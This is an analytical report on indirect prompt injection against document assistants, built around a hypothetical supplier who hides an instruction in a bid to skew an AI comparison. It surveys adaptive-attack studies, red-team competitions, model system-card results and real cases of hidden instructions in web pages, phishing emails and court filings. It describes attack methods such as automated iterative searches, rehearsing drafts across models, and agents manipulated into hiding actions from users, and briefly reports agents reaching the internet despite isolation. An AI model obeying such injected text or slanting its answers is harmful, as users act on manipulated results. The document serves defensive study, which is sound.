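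The form for each bid might record the annual price and the yearly increase. Suppose A charges €300,000 a year for three years, or €900,000 in total. C charges €280,000 in the first year and 10% more each year after that, or €926,800 in total. If the forms are filled in correctly, A is cheaper. If C's injected instruction makes the model enter an increase of zero, C's total falls to €840,000 and C wins. This one false entry changes the result even though C cannot alter A's figures and the arithmetic is correct.

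Beurer-Kellner and colleagues observe that an applicant could get the same advantage by sending a particularly good-looking CV. This is less reassuring for a contract. A supplier that falsely promises stable prices in its bid may have to keep the promise, but C stated the increase correctly in its contract and only the buyer's summary is wrong. The buyer can at least see from the form which figures to check.

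The protection also depends on choosing the right fields in advance. If the form has no field for price increases, the comparison will omit a clause about them even when no one has attempted an attack. A notebook-style tool is meant to answer any question about its sources, including questions that require reading several together, and a fixed form removes much of that ability.

Citations are a weaker substitute. In another case study, an assistant summarises product reviews and cites a passage for each advantage and drawback. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that these citations can help confirm why the assistant chose a product, but may not show why it did not choose the others.

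### Asking the user first

When a rule cannot decide whether an action is safe, the software can ask the user. This helps only if the software waits for the reply, which Notion AI did not do, and the user thinks before answering. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. CaMeL's designers are also concerned about user fatigue. Writing about CaMeL, Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who had recently fallen for a phishing attack while jet-lagged.

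A careful user can also approve something harmful that they cannot see. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an email in which the assistant has put private data in invisible characters.

Some requests require untrusted text to trigger an action. For example, a user may ask an assistant to read an email and, if it contains an invitation, add the meeting to the calendar. Narisetty and colleagues write that nobody has a principled account of which tasks of this kind can be secured.

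Approval works best when the user can judge the action at a glance, for instance by looking at the recipient of an email. But the buyer can't judge a ranking this way and has to go back to the bids to confirm that C is the best choice.

### A first test against an attacker who adapts

Researchers have mostly tested defences outside the model against fixed lists of attacks. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published a small test of one such defence, Progent, in which the attacker knew the defence. Progent checks each action an agent proposes against a set of rules. Ordinary software enforces the rules, but a language model writes them for each task and can loosen them as the task proceeds.

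The model that writes the rules is the obvious weak point. The adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a routine, already approved step to try to get the model to add it to the permitted actions. The researchers ran the test three times on three sets of AgentDojo tasks, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to act as the agent and to write the rules.

| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
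| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success rate | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User's tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, probably because wording mild enough to seem harmless to the rule-writing model was also less likely to work on the agent. This agrees with the results of Progent's designers, whose own adaptive attacks succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time.

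This is encouraging but weak evidence. Narisetty and colleagues tried a single hand-written attack, and they say the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They did not try an attack that uses only permitted actions, or one optimised with access to the model's internals. Their company, LaunchSafe, is building its own tools on the same principle. Progent also made the agent fail about 40% of the tasks it would otherwise have completed, and required around 15 times as many calls to the language model.

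One of the three sets of tasks involved office work such as reading emails and calendars. The attacks never succeeded on these tasks, even without a defence. In one example the researchers examined, the agent read an instruction hidden in a calendar entry, ignored it, and correctly listed the user's appointments. They suggest that small models tend to keep to the user's question when the task is only to read and answer. This offers limited reassurance about document assistants, because the test measured whether the agent carried out the attacker's task, not whether its answers were slanted.

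*INFUSE* (2026) had less success with the same ideas when it adapted Progent and the main principle of CaMeL to agents that work by typing commands into a computer. Neither adaptation clearly reduced attacks, and Progent lowered the share of completed tasks by 64% to 75% for three of the four models with data on task completion. The result applies only to these adaptations, and the CaMeL one was simplified, but it suggests that the principle is hard to transfer to a new kind of agent.

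### What separation leaves unsolved

Christodorescu and colleagues favour separating instructions from data but doubt that this would fully solve the problem, because a false value in a document could still reach a tool. When people want an assistant to follow instructions it finds in a document, the software would also need a reliable rule for deciding which ones to follow, and none exists.

Someone also has to write the rules that the software enforces. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can ask for a fixed set of permissions, but an assistant's task changes with each request. A rule such as "do not share sensitive data" is clear enough to a person, but software can enforce it only if it specifies which data is sensitive and what counts as sharing. A language model can translate the request into precise rules, as in Progent, but then the protection again depends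 partly on a model. Christodorescu and colleagues call for methods of checking that the formal rules match what the user meant, and describe this as an open research problem.

The enforcing software can have faults too. In an incident at OpenAI that involved no outside attacker, agents that were supposed to be cut off from the internet reached it through a shared service for installing software packages. Christodorescu and colleagues see this as a reason to build the barriers more thoroughly. They point out that engineers can inspect an explicit rule and check it against a specification, and that tightening it does not reopen what it already blocked. Retraining a model comes with no guarantee that it will still resist the attacks it resisted before.

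Tracking where data came from becomes much less useful once a language model has mixed it. Nobody can yet tell which inputs influenced which parts of a model's output, so the only safe assumption is that every input influenced every part. A comparison of the three bids that takes the budget into account would therefore carry the tags of all three suppliers and of the buyer's private note. Software can use those tags to stop the comparison from leaving the company, but not to keep Bidder C's influence out of it, because a rule against showing the buyer anything that depends on C's file would block every comparison that includes C.

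## What happens when attackers adapt to a defence

Software around the model cannot stop Bidder C's bid from influencing a comparison that includes it, so a fair ranking depends on the model ignoring the injected instruction. Some defences inside the model look good enough when tested against a fixed list of attacks. In one such test, by He and colleagues, PIGuard and Meta SecAlign each let through fewer than 4% of attacks. But C can keep rewriting its bid until a draft works.

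### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences using attacks that adapt to the defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ten were defences against prompt injection, and the other two were against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its developer's rules.

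Most of the attacks came from programs that repeatedly propose an injected instruction, run it against the defended model, score the result and use the score to write better versions. The researchers used three kinds of program. One calculates from the model's internals which changes to the text would help, another trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for successes, and the third keeps the best attempts and has a language model vary them. The researchers gave the programs plenty of computing power to find out whether an attacker could break each defence at all, however much computation that took. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants.

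These are the results for the ten defences against prompt injection:

| Defence | Type | Success rate of adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detector | Over 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | Over 90% |
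| Model Armor | Detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret task | 100% |
| MELON | Looks for actions that do not depend on the user's request | 95% |

Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the rate was as low as 1% for spotlighting and sandwiching and 2% for Meta SecAlign. The adaptive attacks got past Model Armor, a commercial Google product, protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two jailbreak defences did no better, with attacks succeeding 98% and 100% of the time.

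PIGuard has the lowest rate, but the figures are not a ranking of the defences, because the researchers mostly tested each one on the tasks its designers had used. The researchers still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

The search program had some advantages that a real attacker may lack. For example, it saw each detector's confidence score, which a notebook-style tool would not show to Bidder C. But the human participants had only limited information about the system they were attacking, and they still did better than the program. On a subset of scenarios that both tried, the program succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Keeping MELON's design secret also helped little, since the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked.

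Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, found the same pattern seven months earlier. They tested eight defences on an agent built on Vicuna-7B and six of them on one built on Llama 3 8B. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence tested on each agent.

Static tests can be misleading. The original attacks on the Llama agent succeeded only 9% of the time even without a defence, which made it look fairly safe, but adaptive attacks succeeded in over 50% of cases with a defence in place. One detector flagged 61% of the original attacks but only 10% of the adaptive ones on the Llama agent, and 1% on the Vicuna agent. These are small, old models, and the attackers had full access to the models and the defences. Bidder C has no such access to Gemini, so the exact rates are weak evidence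 about NotebookLM.

Nasr and colleagues think training failed in their tests because the designers had trained the models against attacks prepared in advance. In image recognition, where researchers have studied the problem for longer, only training that keeps generating new attacks has given meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack it generates. GPT-Red and CoER train language models in roughly this way. The failure of StruQ and Meta SecAlign is therefore not good evidence that the newer training fails, and the newer models need their own adaptive tests. A model that passes such a test might still fail against a better attacker.

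### A public competition

In a larger competition, people attacked the leading models themselves. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI companies and the British and American government institutes for AI security. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

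The 41 scenarios involved agents that used tools such as email, wrote software, or operated a computer through its screen. In each, the participant controlled a single piece of outside text, such as an email or a code comment, and had to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios the agent's reply also had to hide this from the user. Prizes totalled $40,000.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. These results exclude four trial scenarios. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants were not running out of attacks when the competition ended.

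Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single exchange, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers usually have to guess. That information did give participants an advantage, but the rates also depend on skill. They average over beginners and experts, and a few skilled participants probably influenced the results disproportionately. A skilled attacker with the same information could exceed the stated upper bound.

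The researchers then took 2,679 of the successful attacks and tried each on all 13 models and two others. Success rates ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba. Attacks that had worked on the more resistant models worked most widely. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models, while none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 scenarios and nine models.

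Bidder C therefore does not need to know which model the buyer uses. It can test drafts on the most resistant model available, and a draft that works there has a fair chance of working on others. It may still fail with the buyer, because a model's responses vary from one run to the next. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, half or more worked again. C could allow for this by running each promising draft several times and sending the one that works most often.

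Google's models also appear to have improved. The repeated attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that difference may come from the choice of attacks, because participants had written some of them against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro.

### Claude under fixed and adaptive attacks

AI companies now publish results from both kinds of test on their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports five tests that are useful to compare. One uses a fixed benchmark that Gray Swan built from its competitions. Three use Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to attack a given set of scenarios. The fifth reuses attacks that professional testers developed against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. The percentages are shares of attempts.

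| Test | Attacks | Without detectors | With detectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed benchmark, 37 scenarios | Selected from competitions | 0.1% | No result |
| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | Reused from tests of Opus 4.7 | 2.64%, 10 scenarios broken | 0%, none broken |
| Operating a computer, 14 scenarios | Adaptive | 0.07%, 2 broken | 0.07%, 2 broken |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Adaptive, older version of Shade | 9.26%, 31 broken | 2.05%, 18 broken |
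| Coding, 40 scenarios | Adaptive, newer version of Shade | 56.87%, 38 broken | 12.80%, 36 broken |

The fixed benchmark consists of 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. They succeeded against Fable 5.1 in only five of 7,124 runs. An attacker with 15 attempts would have succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash (the most resistant model from another company), and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. On its own, this result could suggest that the problem was nearly solved.

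The two coding tests used the same 40 scenarios and allowed 200 attempts at each, but the second used a newer version of Shade, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The success rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93% against Claude Opus 5 without detectors, and from 0.3% to 19.47% against Claude Sonnet 5, which had looked almost immune. The models had not changed, so a low success rate may reflect a weak attacker as much as a resistant model.

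Anthropic describes the coding tests as highly permissive, because Shade trained on the same scenarios used in the test and had many attempts at each. A real attacker rarely knows the target so well, and repeated attempts increase the risk of discovery. Bidder C is between these two cases, because it can rehearse unnoticed but has to guess the buyer's question and what the other bids contain.

Much of the result for Fable 5.1 concerns a different model. When Anthropic's filters detect material related to hacking or dangerous biology, they can pass the request to an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the newer Shade and no detectors, they passed on about 64% of requests. The figures imply that roughly nine in ten attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded.

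That is impressive, but Fable 5.1 is not immune. The filters had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so the remaining 2,826 may have contained weaker attacks. In the browsing test, 8 of the 29 attacks that succeeded without detectors were on Fable 5.1 itself, as was one of the two that succeeded in the computer-use test. The newer Shade also succeeded against Opus 5 without the help of an older model.

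Users of Anthropic's products get the same substitution, so the combined rate applies to programmers. It is probably too pessimistic for someone comparing bids, whose documents would rarely set off a filter for hacking. On the fixed benchmark, the older model took over in roughly half of the coding runs but in fewer than 10% of the runs with other tools or computer use.

In the most reassuring result, no attack worked in any of 110 browsing scenarios when Anthropic turned on all its safeguards, which combine detectors with a check on the agent's actions. Each scenario allowed ten attempts. But these attacks came from tests of Opus 4.7, and nobody had revised them for Fable 5.1 or its safeguards, so this was not an adaptive test. The sample is also too small to show that successful attacks are extremely rare. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations users encounter, the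 result would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with attacks succeeding in up to 2.7% of those situations.

The computer test is better evidence for the optimistic view. Shade trained on those 14 scenarios too, but only 2 of its 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. However, Gray Swan's stronger attacker was for coding environments, and the coding results show how much difference a stronger attacker can make.

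### Why an average success rate can mislead

With detectors on, the older version of Shade succeeded in 2.05% of its attempts at the coding scenarios. If every attempt had had that chance, independently of the others, the probability of breaking a given scenario at least once in 200 attempts would have been

1 − (1 − 0.0205)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

so Shade should have broken about 39 of the 40 scenarios. It broke 18.

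A rate of 2.05% means about 164 successes in 8,000 attempts, all of them in 18 of the 40 scenarios. The average success rate in those 18 was about 4.6%, while all 4,400 attempts in the other 22 failed. Some tasks are probably much easier to attack than others. The attempts may also have been too similar, since a program that has learned a few tricks will keep failing wherever those tricks do not work.

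The buyer would therefore learn little from an average of 2%. Bidder C may need only a couple of dozen drafts if comparing bids is one of the vulnerable tasks, but 200 may not be enough if it isn't. The newer version of Shade broke 36 of the 40 scenarios with detectors on, including at least 18 of the 22 that had held.

The competition had a similar pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.5% succeeded. If they had spread those attempts evenly over the 37 scenarios, about 324 each, and every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, they would have broken about 80% of the scenarios. They broke 35%. Participants could choose which scenarios to attack, so this comparison is rougher than the one for Shade.

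### Figures for newer models

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its GPT-6 Sol model scored 97.13% for robustness against indirect prompt injection and 99.99% against direct injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded, compared with one direct attack in 10,000. The indirect form is the one that matters to a buyer who uploads other people's files. The results for Claude show that such a score could be very different with a stronger attacker.

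PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a leaderboard from November 2026, compares 22 models from different companies. PromptArmor, the company that demonstrated the Notion AI leak, took a collection of professional tasks and used software to add attacks based on ones its researchers had found in real products. In one task, for example, the agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attacker might aim to steal data or make unauthorised changes to a system. These are the attack success rates for a newer and an older model from each of four companies:

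| Company | Newer model | Older model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 2.4% (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 22.4% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) |
| OpenAI | 7.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | 33.3% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Anthropic | 10.0% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 10.0% (Claude Opus 5) |
| xAI | 33.3% (Grok 4.7) | 91.4% (Grok 4.5) |

The differences between the top models are small compared with the uncertainty. Gemini 4 Argon came second with 4.3%, but PromptArmor gives a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points for that figure and 2.2 for Gemini 4 Carbon's, so their order could easily be reversed. The difference between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance.

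Newer models usually did better than older ones from the same company, but not always. Attacks succeeded 50.0% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with 31.4% against the earlier Kimi K3. A third of the attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red. Claude Fable 5.2, which replaced Fable 5.1 on 9 November according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), did no better here than Opus 5.

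PromptArmor sells security services and benefits if AI agents look dangerous. It advertises FrontierBreach as having the highest success rates on leading models and as the only known benchmark with any success against Gemini 4 Carbon. The attacks it chose may therefore be harsher than those most users face. Gray Swan's fixed benchmark gives a very different result for Claude Opus 5, with a success rate of 4.8% even after 15 attempts. The two benchmarks use different tasks and attacks, and neither figure is the model's true vulnerability.

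Still, the leaderboard is useful for a rough choice between models. A buyer would be much safer from these attacks with Gemini 4 Carbon than with Grok 4.5. The leaderboard does not show whether this advantage would hold against an attacker who specifically targeted Gemini 4 Carbon, which matters for Google's tools because so many people use them.

### From agents to questions about documents

Most of these results concern agents, and an attack counted as successful when the agent took an action, such as sending data or running a command. A notebook-style tool can do much less. Bidder C's injected instruction also has to survive the conversion to text and turn up in the search for relevant passages, whereas the tests usually ensured that the model read the attack. For both reasons, the success rates may overstate the danger to the buyer.

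But they may also understate it, because ranking C higher requires no unusual action that a model could learn to refuse. If A and C are close, the model may only have to weigh delivery times slightly more and price slightly less for C to come out ahead. The agent tests would not count this as a successful attack, because they check for a specific action.

Two of the experiments by Nasr and colleagues are closer to the buyer's situation, since the model only had to read a text and answer. In the test of StruQ, the attacker could add words to the text, and every time got the model to produce a fixed phrase instead of the correct answer. In the test of Data Sentinel, the model had to judge, for example, whether a text was positive or negative, and the attacker had to make it judge whether the text was spam instead. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a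 model with no defence.

These experiments show that adaptive attacks can take over an answer even when the model has no tools. However, the tasks were much simpler than comparing long bids, and the attacks replaced the user's task with a different one. A buyer who asked for a comparison and got a verdict on spam would notice at once. Neither experiment measured how easily an attacker can bias an answer that still looks like a proper reply.

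Phan and colleagues' test of MINE is closer still, because the model answered questions about passages and the attacker knew the defence. Even in long passages, the attacks succeeded less than a quarter of the time, far less often than most of those in *The Attacker Moves Second*. But the attacker did not run a long automated search for wording that worked. The results for Shade suggest that a more persistent attacker would do better, but these figures are not enough to estimate how much better.

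One scenario in the public competition combined an action with a distorted answer. A user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controlled the text of a marketing email in the same inbox. Dziemian and colleagues show a successful attack in which the assistant marked another sender's email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of the summary. The assistant needed mailbox access to mark the email as read, but any model that writes summaries can leave something out. An instruction in Bidder C's file could likewise make an assistant omit a favourable clause in Bidder A's file from its summary.

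## How often real documents carry injected instructions

An attack that succeeds 2% of the time is a small problem if one bid in a million contains an injected instruction, but a serious one if one in ten does. Nobody seems to have counted injected instructions in bids, though researchers have counted them on the public web. Security companies and courts have also described individual cases in emails and legal filings.

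### Web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses in the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public web archive. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions and reviewed the matches, partly by hand. More than half were harmless, such as tutorials on prompt injection. The rest were 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

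The true number is higher. The search could miss instructions in other languages or unusual wording, and it did not cover most pages that require a login. It would also have missed a false claim that an independent panel had rated Bidder C's bid the best, because such a sentence contains none of the typical phrases.

But most of these instructions would do little to someone using a document assistant. Khodayari and colleagues added two more sources of data and classified 15,387 instructions, some under several headings. Many seemed to be aimed at programs that collect web pages in bulk. For example, 8,469 were meant to make a model produce rubbish such as random numbers, and 4,093 were meant to stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material. Only 1,521 were meant to improve the reputation of a product, person or source, including 502 that demanded positive reviews and 48 that promoted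 a job candidate. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets. About half of the instructions were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page, so a tool that keeps only the page's text would discard them.

Google scanned the same archive and reported in April 2026 that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It searched for typical phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and had people review the results. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. The malicious ones aimed to steal data or delete files, but most looked like experiments by individual website owners. Google found few signs of the more advanced techniques that researchers published in 2025.

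The 32% figure is hard to interpret because Google did not publish the counts behind it. A rise from 25 pages to 33 would give the same percentage as a rise from 25,000 to 33,000. Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication.

Some websites already carry hidden instructions with a clearer criminal purpose. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. Unit 42, another company's research team, found a scam page with hidden text meant to get the page past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

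Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obey injected instructions already on the web. For 100 of the instructions, they asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. The models obeyed in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text and in 1.1% when they received its HTML code, which can reveal that text is hidden. Small models obeyed in 8.0% of plain-text runs. Commercial models such as GPT obeyed in 5 of 800 runs across all formats. NotebookLM keeps only the plain text of a web page, the format in which models obeyed more often, but it uses a much stronger model than the small ones in this test.

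### Phishing emails

In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described a phishing email aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The recipient saw a password-protected attachment, with the password in the message. Hidden text was meant to make the assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email was meant to make the assistant put a change to a supplier's payment details on the user's task list. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Arntz (2026) adds in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* that hidden text reaches the model only if the tool keeps it when preparing the email.

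Later that month another company, Sublime Security, found fake invoices for around $88,000 in emails to financial controllers. Invisible text in the emails instructed any AI assistant to forward the message and its PDF to an address that looked like the recipient company's own accounts address. A forwarded invoice could have entered the payment process without the controller doing anything. When Sublime tested the email on several models, some did not mention the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some identified the attack and recommended reporting it. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the campaign but no case in which an assistant forwarded an invoice or a company paid one.

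Hidden text in an email is often not an instruction. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) describes more than a million phishing emails in which criminals hid harmless text to make the message look innocent to a filter. IT Brew's examples are an Adidas newsletter and an entire romance novel. A researcher who had seen a few dozen such emails in one week told the outlet, "We did not see it work". Microsoft (2026) measured a sharp rise in invisible characters that began on 9 February and lasted about three months, but linked it to ordinary phishing. Counting hidden text as prompt injection would therefore greatly overestimate the number of attacks on assistants.

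Criminals can now buy software that generates emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with injected instructions. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in the summer of 2026, describes such software advertised on closed forums from about $150 a month. Proofpoint calls these methods experimental and had not seen the email version in regular or large-scale use. In one sample PDF, the instruction was in a place where an assistant might never read it. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have had little reason to switch to these methods because deceiving people still works well.

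That reasoning applies to criminals who can choose between deceiving a person and deceiving a machine. A job applicant or a bidder has to submit a document anyway, so adding an instruction for the machine takes almost no extra effort.

### Court filings and scientific papers

In a motion filed in a Connecticut court in July 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer hid tiny white text on a white background. The text instructed any AI model reading the motion to agree with it, according to the ruling quoted in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*. A court employee noticed an odd stretch of blank space in two of the plaintiff's filings and found the text. Zeller points out in *First U.S. Court Sanctions a Litigant for Hiding AI Instructions* that no AI system had read it. The judge sanctioned the plaintiff for the attempt.

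Brazilian courts have had similar cases. One court fined two lawyers for white text that instructed its AI tools not to challenge their petition, according to Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026). In Bahia, the court's AI tool detected the hidden text, according to an AI-generated summary of news reports in the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026).

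These attempts all failed, but courts can only punish the attempts they discover, so these cases do not show that such attempts usually fail. If the Connecticut plaintiff had put the white text between ordinary paragraphs, without leaving a conspicuous gap, the employee might not have noticed it.

Some scientists have also hidden instructions in their papers to influence reviewers. In July 2025 the news outlet Nikkei Asia found such instructions in 17 papers posted online before publication, with lead authors from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions asked AI systems for a positive review or told them not to mention weaknesses. Journals and conferences generally expect people to judge papers, so the instructions could affect a review only if the reviewer gave the paper to an AI assistant. Nikkei did not show that any review had changed.

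### From presence to effect

None of these reports identifies a victim. An injected instruction can do harm only if someone gives the document to an assistant, the passage containing the instruction reaches the model, and the model follows it. The Connecticut motion never reached an assistant.

In tools that search a large collection of documents, many injected instructions would fail because the search does not select them. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* tested this on 11 collections that researchers use to compare search methods, the largest with 8.8 million documents. The study planted one hostile document for each question, and when the instruction in it was unrelated to the question, the search never ranked the document among the five best matches.

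Text built for a particular question did far better, ranking among the five best matches nearly every time in most collections and usually more than 80% of the time in the hardest ones. Preparing it cost as little as $0.21 per question. The size of the collection made no visible difference, but the attack was harder when many legitimate documents closely matched the question.

The attacker needed to know the question and have access to the embedding model behind the search. Text built with one small open model was among the best matches only 10% of the time when the search used an OpenAI model. Some other pairs of models worked much better, so an attacker who guesses the wrong embedding model can still sometimes succeed.

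Bidder C hardly needs such techniques, because the buyer's question will retrieve passages from its bid anyway. Retrieval therefore protects people mainly from instructions that strangers have put on the web, and much less from those written by someone who knows what the reader will ask.

### Random pages and interested senders

The expected number of successful injections is

N × h × r × s

where N is the number of documents, h the share that contain an injected instruction, r the chance that the instruction reaches the model, and s the attack success rate once it does. The table below assumes that every instruction reaches the model (r = 1), which is too pessimistic for web pages. Only the share for web pages is a measurement. The other shares and all the success rates are assumptions.

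| Reader | Documents | Share with an injected instruction | Attack success rate | Expected successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone reading random web pages | 1,000 | 1 in 124,000 (measured) | 2% (assumed) | 0.00016 |
| A recruiter reading CVs | 1,000 | 1 in 100 (assumed) | 2% (assumed) | 0.2 |
| A recruiter whose hostile applicants rehearsed | 1,000 | 1 in 100 (assumed) | 20% (assumed) | 2 |
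| A buyer comparing bids from suppliers who may have rehearsed | 3 | 1 in 100 (assumed) | 20% (assumed) | 0.006 |

Even if applicants had not tested their CVs on an assistant, roughly one recruiter in five would meet a successful injection, compared with about one web reader in 6,200. If the applicants had tested them, the recruiter should expect two successful injections. The buyer should expect only about one in 167 tenders because each tender involves so few documents, but each bid is more than 12,000 times as likely as a random web page to carry a successful injection.

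The assumed 1% could easily be wrong, but even if only one CV in 1,000 contained an injected instruction, each CV would still be 124 times as likely to contain one as a random web page. The measured web rate is too low because the search missed some instructions, but random web pages would be as risky as these CVs only if the search had missed more than 99% of the affected pages.

An average over all documents hides this difference. Suppose a company's assistants read 990,000 web pages and 10,000 CVs in a year. At the same rates, they would encounter about 8 hostile web pages and 100 hostile CVs, or one hostile document in 9,300. That average rate is 13 times too high for the web pages and 93 times too low for the CVs. A security team that looked only at the average might conclude that the recruiters faced little risk.

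An injection that changes a ranking pushes its author towards the top, where the user is most likely to act on the answer. If the recruiter invites 20 of the 1,000 applicants to an interview, including both applicants whose injections succeed in the table, the cheats make up 0.2% of the applicants but 10% of the people invited. By contrast, a successful instruction on a random web page might only make the assistant change its tone or print random numbers, which the reader would notice.

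Successes may also come in clusters. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injected instructions in their data, so people seem to copy each other's wording. Suppose all ten hostile applicants copied the same sentence, which has a 20% chance of working on the recruiter's tool and works either for all of them or for none. The expected number of successes is still two, but there is an 80% chance that nobody succeeds and a 20% chance that all ten do. A recruiter who had seen no sign of manipulation in several rounds of hiring could still get a shortlist in the next round that is half made up of applicants who cheated.

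The share of hostile documents can also change once senders learn whether a person or an AI system will read them. An applicant who expects a person to read the CV gains nothing from hiding instructions to an AI system in invisible type. If the buyer announced that an AI assistant would help compare the bids, all three suppliers would have a new reason to hide instructions in theirs, and a rate measured before the announcement would no longer apply.

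## How far users can trust an answer drawn from untrusted documents

The buyer cannot know how likely each bid is to contain an injected instruction, but still has to decide how far to rely on the assistant's comparison. Rehberger warned NotebookLM users on Embrace The Red against implicit trust, and the case for that warning applies to any document assistant:

1. Any source in the model's input can influence the whole answer.
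2. No known defence sets a limit on that influence.
3. The reader often cannot see the influence in the answer.
4. The answer therefore deserves no more implicit trust than its least trusted source.

For the buyer, this means reading the ranking as if Bidder C might have influenced it. It may still be right and can help the buyer find the passages worth reading, but it is not a good enough reason to award a contract.

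### A rule from the 1970s

Computer security has long had a similar rule. Biba's integrity model, from 1977, protects data against improper changes. It gives every program and every piece of data an integrity level, which expresses how far others can rely on it. Under the model's low-water-mark rule, a program may read data from a lower level, but its own level then changes to

new level = min(old level, level of the data)

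and from then on it may only change data at or below its new level. Suppose the buyer's own notes are at level 3 and the bids at level 1. An assistant that starts at level 3 stays there while it reads the notes and drops to 1 when it opens the first bid. Reading another level 3 document afterwards does not bring it back up.

Narisetty and colleagues apply the rule to AI agents. A model that has read untrusted data drops to a lower level and is no longer allowed to authorise actions that require a high level, such as awarding a contract. A stricter version of Biba's model forbids programs from reading lower-level data at all, so the buyer would not be able to let the assistant read the bids.

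Some recent designs for AI agents treat whatever the model writes as no more trustworthy than its least trusted source. *ClawMMU* (2026) gives anything an agent stores in its memory the lowest authority of the inputs it came from. In *SPA* (2026), a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted, so having a model rewrite an attacker's text doesn't make it trusted. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) treats combined information as trusted only if all its sources are.

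These rules assume that someone can rank the sources, but the buyer may have no reason to trust one supplier less than another. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a label that needs no ranking because it lists the people who might have written a document. A comparison drawn from several documents would carry their combined lists, and the buyer could then ask what each person listed stands to gain.

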